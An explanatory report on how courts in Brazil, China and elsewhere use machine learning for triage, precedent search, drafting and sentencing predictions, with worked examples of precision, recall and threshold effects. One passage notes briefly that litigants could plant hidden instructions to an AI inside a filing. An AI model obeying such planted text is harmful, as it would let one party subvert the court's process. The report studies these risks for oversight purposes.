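# Lessons from courts that already use machine learning to process cases

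## What do courts use machine learning for, and what would it mean to control it?

Courts in Brazil, China, India, Estonia and several other countries use or test machine learning to sort new filings, find earlier rulings, transcribe and translate, summarise case files, and write first drafts of decisions. Machine learning means software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following instructions written by a programmer. In most of these uses a person receives the output and a judge signs the ruling, but by then the software may already have determined where the file went, which precedents were attached to it and what the summary left out.

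Courts use machine learning mainly because of the volume of cases. Brazilian courts have around 79 million lawsuits pending and took in more than 15 million new ones in the first half of 2025, according to Depieri and Meier's *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*. Brazilian judges each issue nine final judgments per working day on average, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026). Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge quoted in Galf's *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (2026), moved to a civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to try AI on a workload he calls absurd in volume and enormously repetitive.

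Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which regulates the administration of most of the country's courts, has surveyed their AI projects since 2020. In 2023 it counted 140 projects across 62 of 91 courts, but Depieri and Meier note that courts were developing or using only 63 of them; the other 77 were planned or just beginning. The CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025) lists 178 projects, 102 of them in production. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) gives the latest count, from November 2025, of 157 projects in 43 courts. Of these, 92 were in regular use, 38 were in pilots and most of the rest were still in development. A companion document, the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), describes all 157 as operating, which the status figures contradict.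 The drop from 178 to 157 does not show that courts are abandoning AI, because the two surveys had different respondents: 92 courts and councils in 2024, but only 51 state, labour and federal regional courts in 2025. The 2025 count also excludes tools at the two highest courts.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

Suppose a passenger sues an airline over a cancelled flight. The petition arrives as a PDF, and if it is a scan, software converts the image into text. A triage system then sorts incoming filings by type, subject, urgency or applicable precedent. It might label this petition "consumer, air transport" and route it to the right queue. It might also attach a warning that the lawsuit may be abusive. In mid-2026 the CNJ launched Atalaia, a system for identifying abusive lawsuits, and *Justiça usará IA para combater excesso de processos contra companhias aéreas* (Cardoso, 2026) presents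 the mass of claims against airlines as one of Atalaia's targets. A passenger with a valid claim would have reason to care how often such a system mistakes a common complaint for an abusive one.

Triage can also link the passenger's claim to other cases. In the 2025 survey, 24 projects group cases by similarity, and a handful focus on managing precedents, which includes finding cases to suspend while a higher court settles a question they share. If the software puts the passenger's claim in the wrong group, the court may suspend it for a long time over a question the claim doesn't raise.

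Once the airline has replied, the judge or a clerk has to read the file. Summarising is the most common task in the CNJ's list, with 69 projects. Another 37 projects do semantic search, which looks for passages with similar meaning as well as those with the same words. Similar-case search, which retrieves past rulings that resemble the current case, also belongs to this stage. The passenger's argument may depend on one detail, such as the airline blaming the weather on a clear day, and a summary that omits that detail misrepresents the case to the judge.

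Drafting comes next, with 56 projects that generate text for anything from routine orders to full judgments. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual that the judicial school of Rio de Janeiro state published in November 2026. Under the manual, AI may organise the parties' arguments, pick out the points in dispute, match evidence to them, search statutes and case law, structure the reasoning, and help to write and revise the decision. The judge must still interpret the law, weigh the evidence and choose the outcome. Queiroz doubts that the two sets of tasks separate so cleanly, since whoever selects and orders the material influences how the judge examines it. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, raise a similar concern about the CNJ's rules, which they think leave decisive stages of judging outside control.

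A court could go further and allow automatic decisions, in which the program's output takes effect without a judge or clerk checking it first. The Blavatnik School of Government found that Brazilian courts were exploring machine learning for sentencing, with prototypes in Rondônia and Rio Grande do Norte. Neither prototype was in use as of March 2026.

If the passenger loses, they can appeal to correct a mistake by the first court or its software, but software may also sort the appeal. Since 2019, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, has had a system called ATHOS that groups appeals raising the same legal issue before the court assigns them to a judge. The Supreme Federal Court has VICTOR, which helps officials check whether an appeal is admissible.

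### Rules, classifiers, searches and language models

Some court software involves no learning. In Roraima, a program called MANADUS distributes warrants to bailiffs by zone and location. It follows a fixed rule that a programmer wrote and anyone with access can read, so if it sends a bailiff to the wrong place, somebody can find the faulty line and change it. Fixed rules can still do harm. The Blavatnik School of Government also lists POTI, a system in Rio Grande do Norte, as plain automation. POTI searches bank accounts for sums owed and transfers blocked money to official accounts, so an error in it would probably matter more to a debtor than an error in a chatbot.

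A learned model has no line of code that explains a particular decision. Triage usually relies on a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to documents. Developers give it thousands of past filings that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the program's labels mostly match the human ones. In a simple version, every word has a weight for the label "air transport", so "flight" raises the score and "tenancy" lowers it. The program adds the weights of the words in a filing to get a sum s, converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), and applies the label if the result exceeds a threshold, for instance 0.5. Larger models also take account of word order and context, but they still produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Because nobody wrote down why a given filing scored 0.61, one has to test the classifier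 on filings whose correct label is known to find out whether it works.

Search by text similarity needs no labels. A model turns each document into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The program then compares the new case with the stored ones, commonly by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

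A value near 1 means the vectors point almost the same way. The program ranks past rulings by this value and returns the top few. The value measures how similar the texts are, but lawyers want rulings that are similar on the point that decides the case. Two judgments about cancelled flights may share nearly every sentence and still reach different outcomes because there was a storm in only one of the cases.

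A language model writes text one small piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Given the passenger's petition, the airline's reply and a request for a draft judgment, it continues with what such a judgment would plausibly contain. The same process produces both real and invented precedents, and both look credible in the draft. A second difficulty, peculiar to language models, is that they receive the court's instructions and the parties' documents as one stream of text, so a party can try to add to a filing an instruction to the AI that human readers can't see.

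Courts now use both the older and newer kinds of system. In the CNJ's 2025 survey, 82 projects use generative AI (which includes language models), 57 use predictive or analytical models such as classifiers, and 17 use both.

### Counting the errors

Three measures recur in claims about court AI, and they are easy to confuse. Take a system that flags abusive lawsuits. True positives (TP) are abusive suits it flags, false positives (FP) are legitimate suits it flags, false negatives (FN) are abusive suits it misses, and true negatives (TN) are legitimate suits it leaves alone. Then:

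precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the system flags. Accuracy is the share of all items, flagged or not, that the system treats correctly.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Out of 1,000 filings, 50 are abusive. The system flags 60, of which 40 are abusive and 20 are not. Its precision is 40/60, or 67 percent; its recall is 40/50, or 80 percent; and its accuracy is 970/1,000, or 97 percent. A court could truthfully report 97 percent accuracy even though one in three flagged filings is not abusive. A program that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate on the same filings, with a recall of zero.

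Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so somebody has to decide which error is worse. That decision affects litigants, even if it looks technical. Precision can also change when a system moves to another court. If the same system were used in a court where only 10 filings in 1,000 are abusive, and its error rates on each kind of filing stayed the same, it would flag about 8 suits correctly and 21 wrongly. Its precision would fall below 30 percent. This matters in Brazil, where 11 of the projects in the 2025 survey began in one court and were adapted by another.

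All three measures require a trusted answer for comparison, and lawyers may well disagree about which suits are abusive. Draft judgments are even harder to assess because a single label can't cover a whole draft. An auditor has to check separately whether each cited precedent exists and supports the point, whether dates and sums match the file, and whether an argument is missing.

### What control requires

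For litigants and the public, control over a court's AI means that someone can see what the system did, correct it, stop it, and learn how often it makes mistakes. A court can have one of these abilities without the others.

Seeing what a system did requires a record of which system handled the passenger's claim, what text went in, what came out, and what the judge did with it. In the CNJ's survey, 41 percent of responding courts reported complete, auditable logs of their systems' operations, and 31 percent reported an automatic record when generative AI contributes to a decision. An internal log helps an inspector but not necessarily the passenger. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports CNJ data showing that only 5.5 percent of judges systematically tell people when they have used AI.

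Correcting means undoing the mistake in the case at hand, by lifting a wrong flag or striking out a false citation. Somebody has to notice the mistake first, and people who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept output without enough scrutiny. Depieri and Meier doubt that anyone will properly review every AI-written draft, despite what official statements promise.

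Neither survey records a court switching off a system that was already in regular use. Courts reported 12 projects discontinued in 2024, none of which had reached production. The 2025 survey lists one discontinued project, a successful proof of concept whose function the Rio de Janeiro court moved into another tool. Perhaps the systems in use all work well enough, but courts may also not find out when one doesn't, or not report it. Depieri and Meier cite research according to which more than 65 percent of recorded projects had been dropped by the end of 2023, but these sources don't show that any court withdrew a working system because of its errors.

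To learn how often a system errs, a court needs an error audit, which is a planned check of a sample of outputs against a trusted answer, with the error rate reported. Of the 157 projects in the CNJ's count, 32 have performance indicators that the court follows regularly and 48 have no formal indicators. Courts publish performance reports for 13. These numbers overstate how much error-checking takes place, since an indicator may track speed or the number of documents processed. Judges may also correct bad drafts without recording the errors, in which case the court doesn't learn the error rate.

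### Why courts are a useful place to look

Opposing parties write the input to a court's AI system, whereas most organisations that use AI write or collect the input themselves. When a passenger sues an airline, for example, each side wants a particular result and can hire a lawyer to find out what the software responds to, and either may try to exploit it. Good results on filings written before the system was introduced therefore don't show how well it will perform once the parties know it is in use.

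Courts also have established ways to check decisions, which other users of AI would need to build. Judges give written reasons, which are often public, so an outsider can look up a citation or compare the reasoning with the law. A party who thinks the result is wrong can appeal to different judges. Errors are therefore more likely to be found than they would be in, say, a company's hiring software.

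Judges' reasons and the right of appeal do not catch every error. Reasons explain the outcome but seldom mention the triage label or search ranking behind it. People appeal when they have lost and can afford to continue, so reversals are a poor sample for estimating an error rate. When an appeal court overturns a ruling, the software that contributed to it stays the same unless someone reports the error back.

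Money is at stake in the passenger's case, and liberty can be at stake in others. The Blavatnik School of Government recounts that in 2024 a Brazilian judge signed a draft that a clerk had produced with ChatGPT without telling him. The draft contained false facts and invented case law, and the defendant was wrongly convicted. A regional inspectorate found no disciplinary offence and shelved the matter. The CNJ then decided to investigate, but the result of the final review is confidential.

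## How do courts sort incoming cases by machine, and how often is the sorting wrong?

Before a judge reads a case, a person or a program has to work out what kind of case it is. At Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, a system called VICTOR does part of this sorting. The court started building it with the University of Brasília at the end of 2017. VICTOR is unusually well documented because its developers published their data and test results, and the court later answered a researcher's written questions about how it runs.

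Other Brazilian courts have similar classifiers that outsiders know much less about. *Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023) lists the models that courts had registered by September 2022 on Sinapses, the CNJ's national platform for sharing court AI. Some predict a case's class or subject, and others detect requests for urgent orders or free legal aid. The list gives each project's stage of development but no error rates.

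### One ruling for many appeals

A party who believes that a court's decision violated the constitution can take it to the Supreme Federal Court through an extraordinary appeal. The court reviews only whether the lower court applied and interpreted the constitution correctly, and does not weigh the evidence again. The appellant must also show "general repercussion", which means that the question matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the appellant's own interest. A constitutional amendment introduced this requirement in 2004.

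The court gives each such question a number and calls it a theme. If ten thousand companies dispute the same tax on the same constitutional ground, the court can settle the theme once and apply the answer to all of their appeals. This only works if somebody recognises that the appeals raise the same question, which their lawyers may have phrased very differently. A wrong match can block an appeal because of a ruling on a question the appellant never raised.

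Recognising themes by hand is slow. Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020) report in *VICTOR* that the court received about 42,000 cases every six months and that people spent 22,000 hours sorting them. That is roughly half an hour per case. Much of the time went on finding the right pages. Ferreira (2018), in *Classificação de peças processuais jurídicas*, a thesis from within the project, describes a team that split case files into documents and labelled each one by hand. Courts across the country had sent the files and used different codes for the same kind of document. Some labels were wrong or incomplete, and some documents appeared twice because a party had resubmitted the case. The filing system also limited each PDF to 10 MB and let lawyers choose the label, so a file labelled as one document might contain several.

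### From scan to theme

VICTOR first has to extract readable text from each file. If the file is purely an image, the program runs optical character recognition, which turns pictures of letters into text. If the file already contains text, the program tests its quality and uses character recognition only when the text is too garbled. Stamps, stains and handwriting make this step harder, and Ferreira reproduces a court certificate that somebody had scanned with part of the page mirrored.

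The program then simplifies the text by removing very common words, cutting the rest down to their stems, and turning a reference such as "Lei 11.419" into a single symbol, so that a later step can treat a citation of that law as one word. *Projeto Victor*, an early account by team members Inazawa, Hartmann and colleagues, describes how the program then labels each document by type and, after that, assigns the whole case a theme.

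Five of the six document types matter for the appeal: the extraordinary appeal itself, the lower appeal court's ruling, the first judge's judgment, court orders, and a filing known by its Portuguese initials, ARE. A party files an ARE when the lower court has refused to send an extraordinary appeal up to the Supreme Federal Court. The sixth, "other", covers everything else, from certificates to attachments.

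One of the models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested reads roughly the first 500 words of each page to recognise the document's type, and gives each of the six labels a probability. A second model then looks at the sequence of pages and can correct a label that doesn't fit its neighbours. Most documents run over several pages, so a page that follows page one of a judgment is probably page two of the same judgment.

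Themes need a different method, because a case may contain dozens of documents and the neural networks in the study could not easily handle texts of that length. Here the program ignores word order and gives every word in the case a weight:

weight = (occurrences in this case) × log(N / n)

N is the number of cases in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every case gets a weight of zero, because log(1) = 0, while a word that is frequent in this case and rare elsewhere gets a high weight. A separate classifier for each theme turns these weights into a score. The program assigns every theme that scores at least 0.5, so a case can receive several themes or none.

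### What the tests found

The published dataset contains 45,532 extraordinary appeals, made up of 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages. Court staff labelled the document types by hand in nearly all of these appeals. Each of the 28 most frequent themes has its own label, and all other themes share a single label. The developers used 70 percent of the appeals to train their models, 15 percent to adjust them and the remaining 15 percent to test them.

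They report results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (defined in the previous section) in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. For document types, on the larger of two versions of the data, the scores in percent were:

| Document type | Each page on its own | Using neighbouring pages |
|---|---|---|
| Lower appeal court's ruling | 71 | 75 |
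| Extraordinary appeal | 69 | 74 |
| ARE | 58 | 63 |
| First judge's judgment | 72 | 78 |
| Court order | 56 | 63 |
| Other | 97 | 98 |
| Average, each type counting equally | 71 | 75 |
| Average, weighted by number of pages | 95 | 95 |

The model's weighted average is high because the great majority of pages are "other", which it recognises easily. It does much worse on the five types that staff are looking for, and it usually errs by labelling those pages "other". Even with the help of neighbouring pages, it mislabelled about 35 percent of the later pages of AREs this way. Staff who relied on the labels would miss these pages because they would have no reason to check those marked "other".

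Ferreira's earlier thesis reported 94 percent accuracy, 93 percent precision and 95 percent recall for its best model. That test used only the first page of each document, after Ferreira removed duplicates. First pages tend to carry a title or a standard opening, so I expect them to be easier to classify than later pages.

Sorting by theme was more accurate. The best method in the 2020 study, which adds up the results of 500 small decision trees, had an average F1 of 88 percent across all labels. Scores for single themes ranged from 69 percent to nearly 100, so an appellant's chance of a correct match depended a good deal on the theme.

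Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested the court experts' belief that the "other" pages contained little information about the theme and that a program would do better without them. They trained one model with those pages and another without them, then tested both on the same 1,486 appeals. The model that used every page scored 90 percent, weighted by theme frequency, and the model without the "other" pages scored 85 percent. This result favored the simpler design, because a theme classifier that uses every page isn't affected by the document classifier's mistakes.

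In all of these tests, the developers divided the appeals at random, so the test cases came from the same pool as the training cases. The scores therefore measure how well the models handle appeals like those they were trained on, but not how well they would do after lawyers change their templates or the court announces a new theme.

### How 96 percent accuracy can hide a total failure

In *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs para classificação de peças*, an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of São Carlos (UFSCar), Bertho (2025) ran a new comparison on the smaller public version of the VICTOR data. Bertho joined the pages of each document and classified whole documents. Of the 25,303 documents in the test, 24,194 were "other", so a program that labelled everything "other" would have been 95.6 percent accurate.

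One of the classifiers was Naive Bayes, a simple and long-established method. It starts from how common each type is, then adjusts that estimate for each word in the document as if the words were independent. When one type makes up 96 percent of the collection, the words must provide very strong evidence to outweigh the starting estimate. The second classifier, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that best separates one type from the rest. Bertho set it to penalise mistakes on each type in inverse proportion to that type's frequency. The training data contained 37,115 "other" documents and 266 AREs, so a mistake on an ARE carried about 140 times the penalty of a mistake on an "other" document. Bertho also adapted two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to the same task. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with the smaller Gemma model in the last column.

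| Document type | Documents in test | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower appeal court's ruling | 197 | 49 | 95 | 93 |
| Extraordinary appeal | 301 | 5 | 75 | 78 |
| ARE | 203 | 0 | 61 | 58 |
| First judge's judgment | 262 | 25 | 88 | 89 |
| Court order | 146 | 30 | 76 | 78 |
| Other | 24,194 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Average, each type counting equally | | 34 | 82 | 83 |
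| Accuracy | 25,303 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

Naive Bayes was 96.1 percent accurate but correctly identified none of the 203 AREs. It made only about 130 fewer mistakes than the program that ignores the text. Its accuracy is within two percentage points of the support vector machine's, so a court comparing them only on accuracy might choose naive Bayes because it is cheaper and think it had lost very little.

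A larger model did not solve the problem either. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached 98.4 percent accuracy, but its average F1 matched the support vector machine's to the nearest point. AREs were still the hardest type for every model, with a best score of 61 percent. In the 2020 study, court orders had been slightly harder than AREs. Bertho tested models on public data, not the software that the court runs. The thesis therefore does not show that VICTOR has this weakness, but it does show that an overall accuracy figure could not rule it out.

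### VICTOR in service

VICTOR was still in use on 11 June 2025, when the court answered questions for *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Coelho, 2025). The court said that VICTOR was fully deployed and that the units using it could ask for new functions. The University of Brasília no longer worked on it. As soon as an extraordinary appeal enters the court's electronic system, the software suggests a theme, and an analyst checks whether the appeal fits it.

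The court had not replaced VICTOR by then, though it had added other tools. VitórIA and RAFA 2030 are also predictive systems, while MARIA uses generative AI to help write judicial documents.

The court told Coelho that VICTOR's share of correct results varies by theme and is around 90 percent for the themes that currently arrive most often. This seems to be the closest thing to a published error rate for VICTOR in service. The court said that users with legal training check the results, but it did not say what the 90 percent is a share of, which period it covers or how many appeals they checked. If they mainly check VICTOR's suggestions, the figure is probably precision, the share of those suggestions that are correct, and does not show how many appeals VICTOR misses.

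The court publishes no regular report on VICTOR's performance because, it says, the software only suggests themes and never assigns one without supervision. Outside researchers dispute this argument. I think it is weak even if the software is always supervised, because supervision helps only with the errors that supervisors notice, and they are much more likely to notice some kinds of error than others.

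### Who notices which error

Suppose that 100,000 appeals arrive and 5,000 of them concern a particular theme. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other appeals. These numbers are invented, but they don't assume a poor classifier.

| | Appeal concerns the theme | Appeal does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 1,900 | 6,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 93,100 | 93,600 |
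| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier sorts 4,500 + 93,100 = 97,600 of the 100,000 appeals correctly, so its accuracy is 97.6 percent. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that are correct, is only 4,500 / 6,400, or about 70 percent. This is because it makes a wrong suggestion for 2 percent of the 95,000 appeals that should get none, which adds 1,900 wrong suggestions to the 4,500 correct ones.

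Analysts or appellants have a fair chance of catching the 1,900 false alarms. Each one reaches an analyst as a suggested theme number, which the analyst can check against the appeal. If the analyst accepts it by mistake, the appellant has a strong reason to object, because the court is about to apply the answer to a different question from the one the appeal raises. Appellants with good lawyers will probably object more often than others.

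The 500 missed appeals are harder to find because they make up about one in 187 of the 93,600 appeals that the classifier did not flag. They proceed as ordinary cases without any alert, and a judge may or may not recognise the theme later. The party who would benefit from the settled answer could point it out, if their lawyer knows about the theme. If nobody notices the theme, the court might decide the same constitutional question differently for two people, which general repercussion exists to prevent.

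An analyst who read all 100,000 appeals as carefully as before would find both kinds of error, but the software would then save hardly any time. It saves time because analysts read the unflagged appeals less closely, and those include all the appeals it missed.

A court could estimate how many appeals its system misses by having people read a random sample of the unflagged ones. In a sample of 2,000, they would expect to find about 11 misses but could easily find 5 or 17 by chance. This would put recall between about 85 and 95 percent, a rough estimate but far better than none. At half an hour per appeal, the reading would take around 1,000 hours, which is substantial but less than 5 percent of the 22,000 hours that the Supreme Federal Court used to spend on sorting every six months.

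Precision would be easier to measure. The court told Coelho that it keeps VICTOR's inferences, and it could compare them with the themes that analysts finally assigned. The court also said that management could order the code opened for an audit.

Rare themes are a separate problem because of the fall in precision described in the previous section. If only 100 of the 100,000 appeals concerned a theme, the same classifier's precision would be about 4 percent, and analysts would soon learn to ignore its suggestions. VICTOR avoids this by automatically switching off themes that seldom arrive. That seems sensible, but staff then have to recognise appeals on those themes unaided. Coelho points out that the public doesn't know which themes are off. An analyst used to suggestions could also take the absence of one to mean that no theme applies, even though VICTOR doesn't check for the themes that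 are switched off.

### Argentina, Colombia and Germany

Performance claims for sorting systems in other countries come mostly from the people who built them. Prometea, which the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires developed with the University of Buenos Aires, matches a new case with earlier ones and drafts an opinion for a prosecutor to check. Its developers have claimed 96 percent accuracy. As with VICTOR's 90 percent, interpreting that figure requires knowing what they counted and how common each type of case was.

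Colombia's Constitutional Court tried out Prometea before announcing its own system, PretorIA, in 2020. The court receives rulings from all over the country on the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting basic rights, and chooses a small number for review. PretorIA labels these rulings by topic and other criteria to help staff find the ones worth reviewing. If it misses a label, someone could lose a chance of review and would be unlikely ever to find out.

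The two German tools deal with mass claims. OLGA, at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, groups car buyers' appeals in the diesel emissions scandal by shared features. Frauke, which the local court in Frankfurt tested as a prototype, handles air passengers' claims like the one in the previous section. It extracts the flight details from the file and proposes standard passages for the judgment. IBM, which worked on both tools, has said that OLGA cuts the time spent on a case by more than half. This is a vendor's claim about speed, and the court could still be making more mistakes.

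## What do similar-case search and deviation warnings do in Chinese courts?

Sorting systems like VICTOR are used mostly before a judge reads the case. Chinese courts also use software while a judge is deciding a case, including similar-case search and deviation warnings. A deviation warning is an alert that a draft ruling or sentence departs from those in similar cases. A judge can easily ignore an unhelpful search result, but a warning is harder to ignore because it concerns the judge's own decision, and in some courts the judge has to justify the departure to a superior.

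### Why the top court wanted similar rulings

The Supreme People's Court (SPC), which sets policy for Chinese courts, promoted "similar judgments for similar cases" during its reforms of 2014 to 2017. *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) explains that a judge should apply the same criteria as earlier rulings by the same court, by the court above it, or in other cases that serve as guidance. The SPC also hoped this would help it supervise trials more effectively.

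Past rulings generally do not bind Chinese judges, but judges rely on them because legislation leaves many questions open. Two courts can answer the same question differently. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), inconsistent judgments were a persistent problem, and the SPC's July 2020 guidance largely formalized what judges were already doing about it.

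There was also a political reason for adopting these tools. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023), an analysis of policy documents, reform plans and white papers, describes a court system with a serious credibility problem in 2012 and a reform programme that treats consistent procedure as a large part of fairness. It concludes that officials also value automation because it lets the Communist Party intervene more easily when the Party thinks it necessary. Both tools were official policy by January 2021, when *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable* (Yang, 2021) listed automatic notifications of similar cases and early warnings of deviation among the courts' measures for applying the law uniformly.

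### From a database to a warning

The software needs a large collection of past rulings. *Smart courts, smart justice* (Papagianneas, 2024) reports that China Judgments Online, which the SPC launched in 2013, held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022. Courts use such databases to suggest similar cases and to set the benchmarks for monitoring decisions. From 2021, however, the SPC restricted public access, and Papagianneas cites research that found large-scale removal of criminal and administrative cases. A search on the public site now shows only the first 600 results. If a court's own software draws on a fuller collection, a defence lawyer can't repeat the search.

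In February 2024 the SPC opened a second, much more selective collection, the People's Court Case Database. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024) reported fears that it would replace the older one. The drafters of its rules meant it for the general public as well as judges, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (2024). Whoever chooses the cases has considerable influence over later rulings, especially because judges must search the database and rule in line with the similar cases in it, a duty described in the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*. The database's search may not have relied much on AI at first. China Daily reports that a legislator suggested adding AI-powered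 filtering, search by meaning and personalised recommendations, and that the SPC responded to legislators' suggestions by improving the database and adding more kinds of cases.

Software that compares cases has to reduce each one to a set of features. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* (2025) describes a simple program for drunk-driving cases. The judge selects factors such as the driver's blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in past cases with those factors. In one Xinjiang court, a mobile app extracts key information from a document and offers it as tags for the judge to choose from. The software can compare cases only on the features it lists. If it has no entry for a driver who was taking an injured child to hospital, the judge sees the same average sentence for that driver as for any other driver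 with the same selected factors.

The program then ranks the past cases. It can use text similarity, which the first section explained, but the 2020 guidance also sets a legal order of priority. Judges should look first at guiding cases, a small group that the SPC has formally selected, then at the SPC's other model cases and rulings, then at those of the provincial high court, and then at those of the courts above their own. Except for guiding cases, they should prefer rulings from the last three years. A program that ranked only by similarity might put a close match from a distant county court above a looser match from the SPC, although the SPC match carries more authority. The judge may search by keyword, statute or case, and is responsible for searching accurately.

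For deviation warnings, the best-described example is a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu province. As the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes it, the platform captures the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences. It issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. The exact formula isn't in that account, but a natural choice would be:

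deviance ratio = |draft sentence − predicted sentence| / predicted sentence

Suppose the platform predicts a sentence of 20 months and the warning threshold is 30 percent. A draft sentence of 24 months is 20 percent above the prediction and causes no warning, but one of 28 months is 40 percent above it and causes a warning.

A fixed threshold suits some offences better than others. If proper sentences for an offence follow a bell curve around the prediction, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the predicted sentence, a 30 percent threshold flags about three drafts in 1,000, and each warning is worth reading carefully. If the standard deviation is 40 percent because the circumstances vary so much, the same threshold flags about 45 percent of drafts. Judges would get used to dismissing warnings, or learn to choose sentences that avoid them.

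Even a well-chosen threshold only identifies unusual sentences. The system bases its prediction on past sentences, so if courts have punished an offence too harshly for years, it will warn a judge who corrects this but not one who continues the practice.

### The 206 system, step by step

Shanghai's "206" system covers criminal cases from police investigation to sentencing. The Shanghai High People's Court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and language technology company. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards the code should apply. According to official media, the system was meant to address three causes of wrongful decisions: weak or illegal evidence, inadequate examination of evidence, and differences between the people handling cases.

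In a theft case, for example, the police put together an electronic file, and the software converts scanned pages into text and picks out the relevant facts. It compares the file with a checklist for that offence and reports what is missing, such as a valuation of the stolen goods. It also looks for contradictions between statements. A false statement that fits the rest of the file would pass both checks. A Shanghai police officer quoted by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice therefore overstated what the software can do when he or she said in 2019 that it made it impossible to fabricate or omit evidence.

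The case then goes to a prosecutor, who decides whether to approve the suspect's arrest and, later, what sentence to recommend. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe how 206 helps with both decisions. The software compares the case with past verdicts on more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the offender, and recommends similar cases and a sentence. It learns from past criminal documents by extracting the statutory penalty range, the starting point for the offence, the sentence the court imposed, and the circumstances that raised or lowered it. Any prejudice in those sentences can carry over into the prediction. For instance, if judges used to give unemployed offenders longer sentences, the software may learn to recommend the same.

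The prosecutor may next show the prediction to the suspect. In 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant admits guilt in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might tell a suspect that the AI predicts three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in exchange for a plea. The prediction can therefore affect the result before a judge has seen it, and the suspect has little way to check whether it is right.

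At trial, 206 can display documents and video clips on courtroom screens as people mention them. It also assesses whether the evidence as a whole meets the standard of proof. The judge can consult its sentencing recommendation, as the prosecutor did. The system is now in its fourth version, and iFlytek has supplied similar ones to Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other provinces. Wu and Lin write that Shanghai is expected to use 206 in all its criminal cases.

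### What the data from Shanghai's prosecutors show

*Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) uses fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service to study three situations in which prosecutors and judges use the 206 system. Cases handled with AI took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 percent of those made without it.

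In their summary of the study, Wu and Lin don't give the number of cases or explain how they chose the comparison group, and both are important for interpreting the 10-point gap in acceptance. With 200 cases in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 19 points. With 2,000 in each, it would be about 7 to 13.

A large sample wouldn't help if the two groups contained different kinds of cases. Suppose judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 percent in complex ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 86 percent of the AI-assisted cases were simple and only 52 percent of the others were, the acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8 and 65.6 percent even though the software had no effect. Simple cases also take less time, so the same imbalance could explain some or all of the 23 percent. These shares are invented, but prosecutors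 who can choose when to use a new tool might well start with routine thefts. A study could avoid the problem by assigning cases to the groups at random, or reduce it by comparing cases of the same offence and difficulty.

If the software did cause the whole increase in acceptance, the recommendations may have become better, or judges may have become more deferential because they knew or guessed that a recommendation came from the system. The software may also have helped prosecutors ask for sentences that judges were ready to give, since it learns from past sentences and so largely predicts what a judge will do. This could save everyone time and make results easier to predict, but it would not make the sentences fairer.

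Agreement between a prosecutor and a judge is especially weak evidence when both have used the same software. Suppose a theft deserves 24 months, but 206 predicts 30 because it misses a mitigating fact. The prosecutor relies on the prediction and recommends 30. The judge also consults 206, takes 30 to be normal, and accepts the recommendation. The acceptance rate rises even though the defendant serves six months too many.

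In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin saw anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgments towards it. Prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts might have justified a different one. This gives good reason to doubt that more agreement means better sentences. But the finding is about prosecutors, while the acceptance rates are about judges. Interviews and observation also can't measure the size of the effect, as controlled experiments on deference elsewhere try to do.

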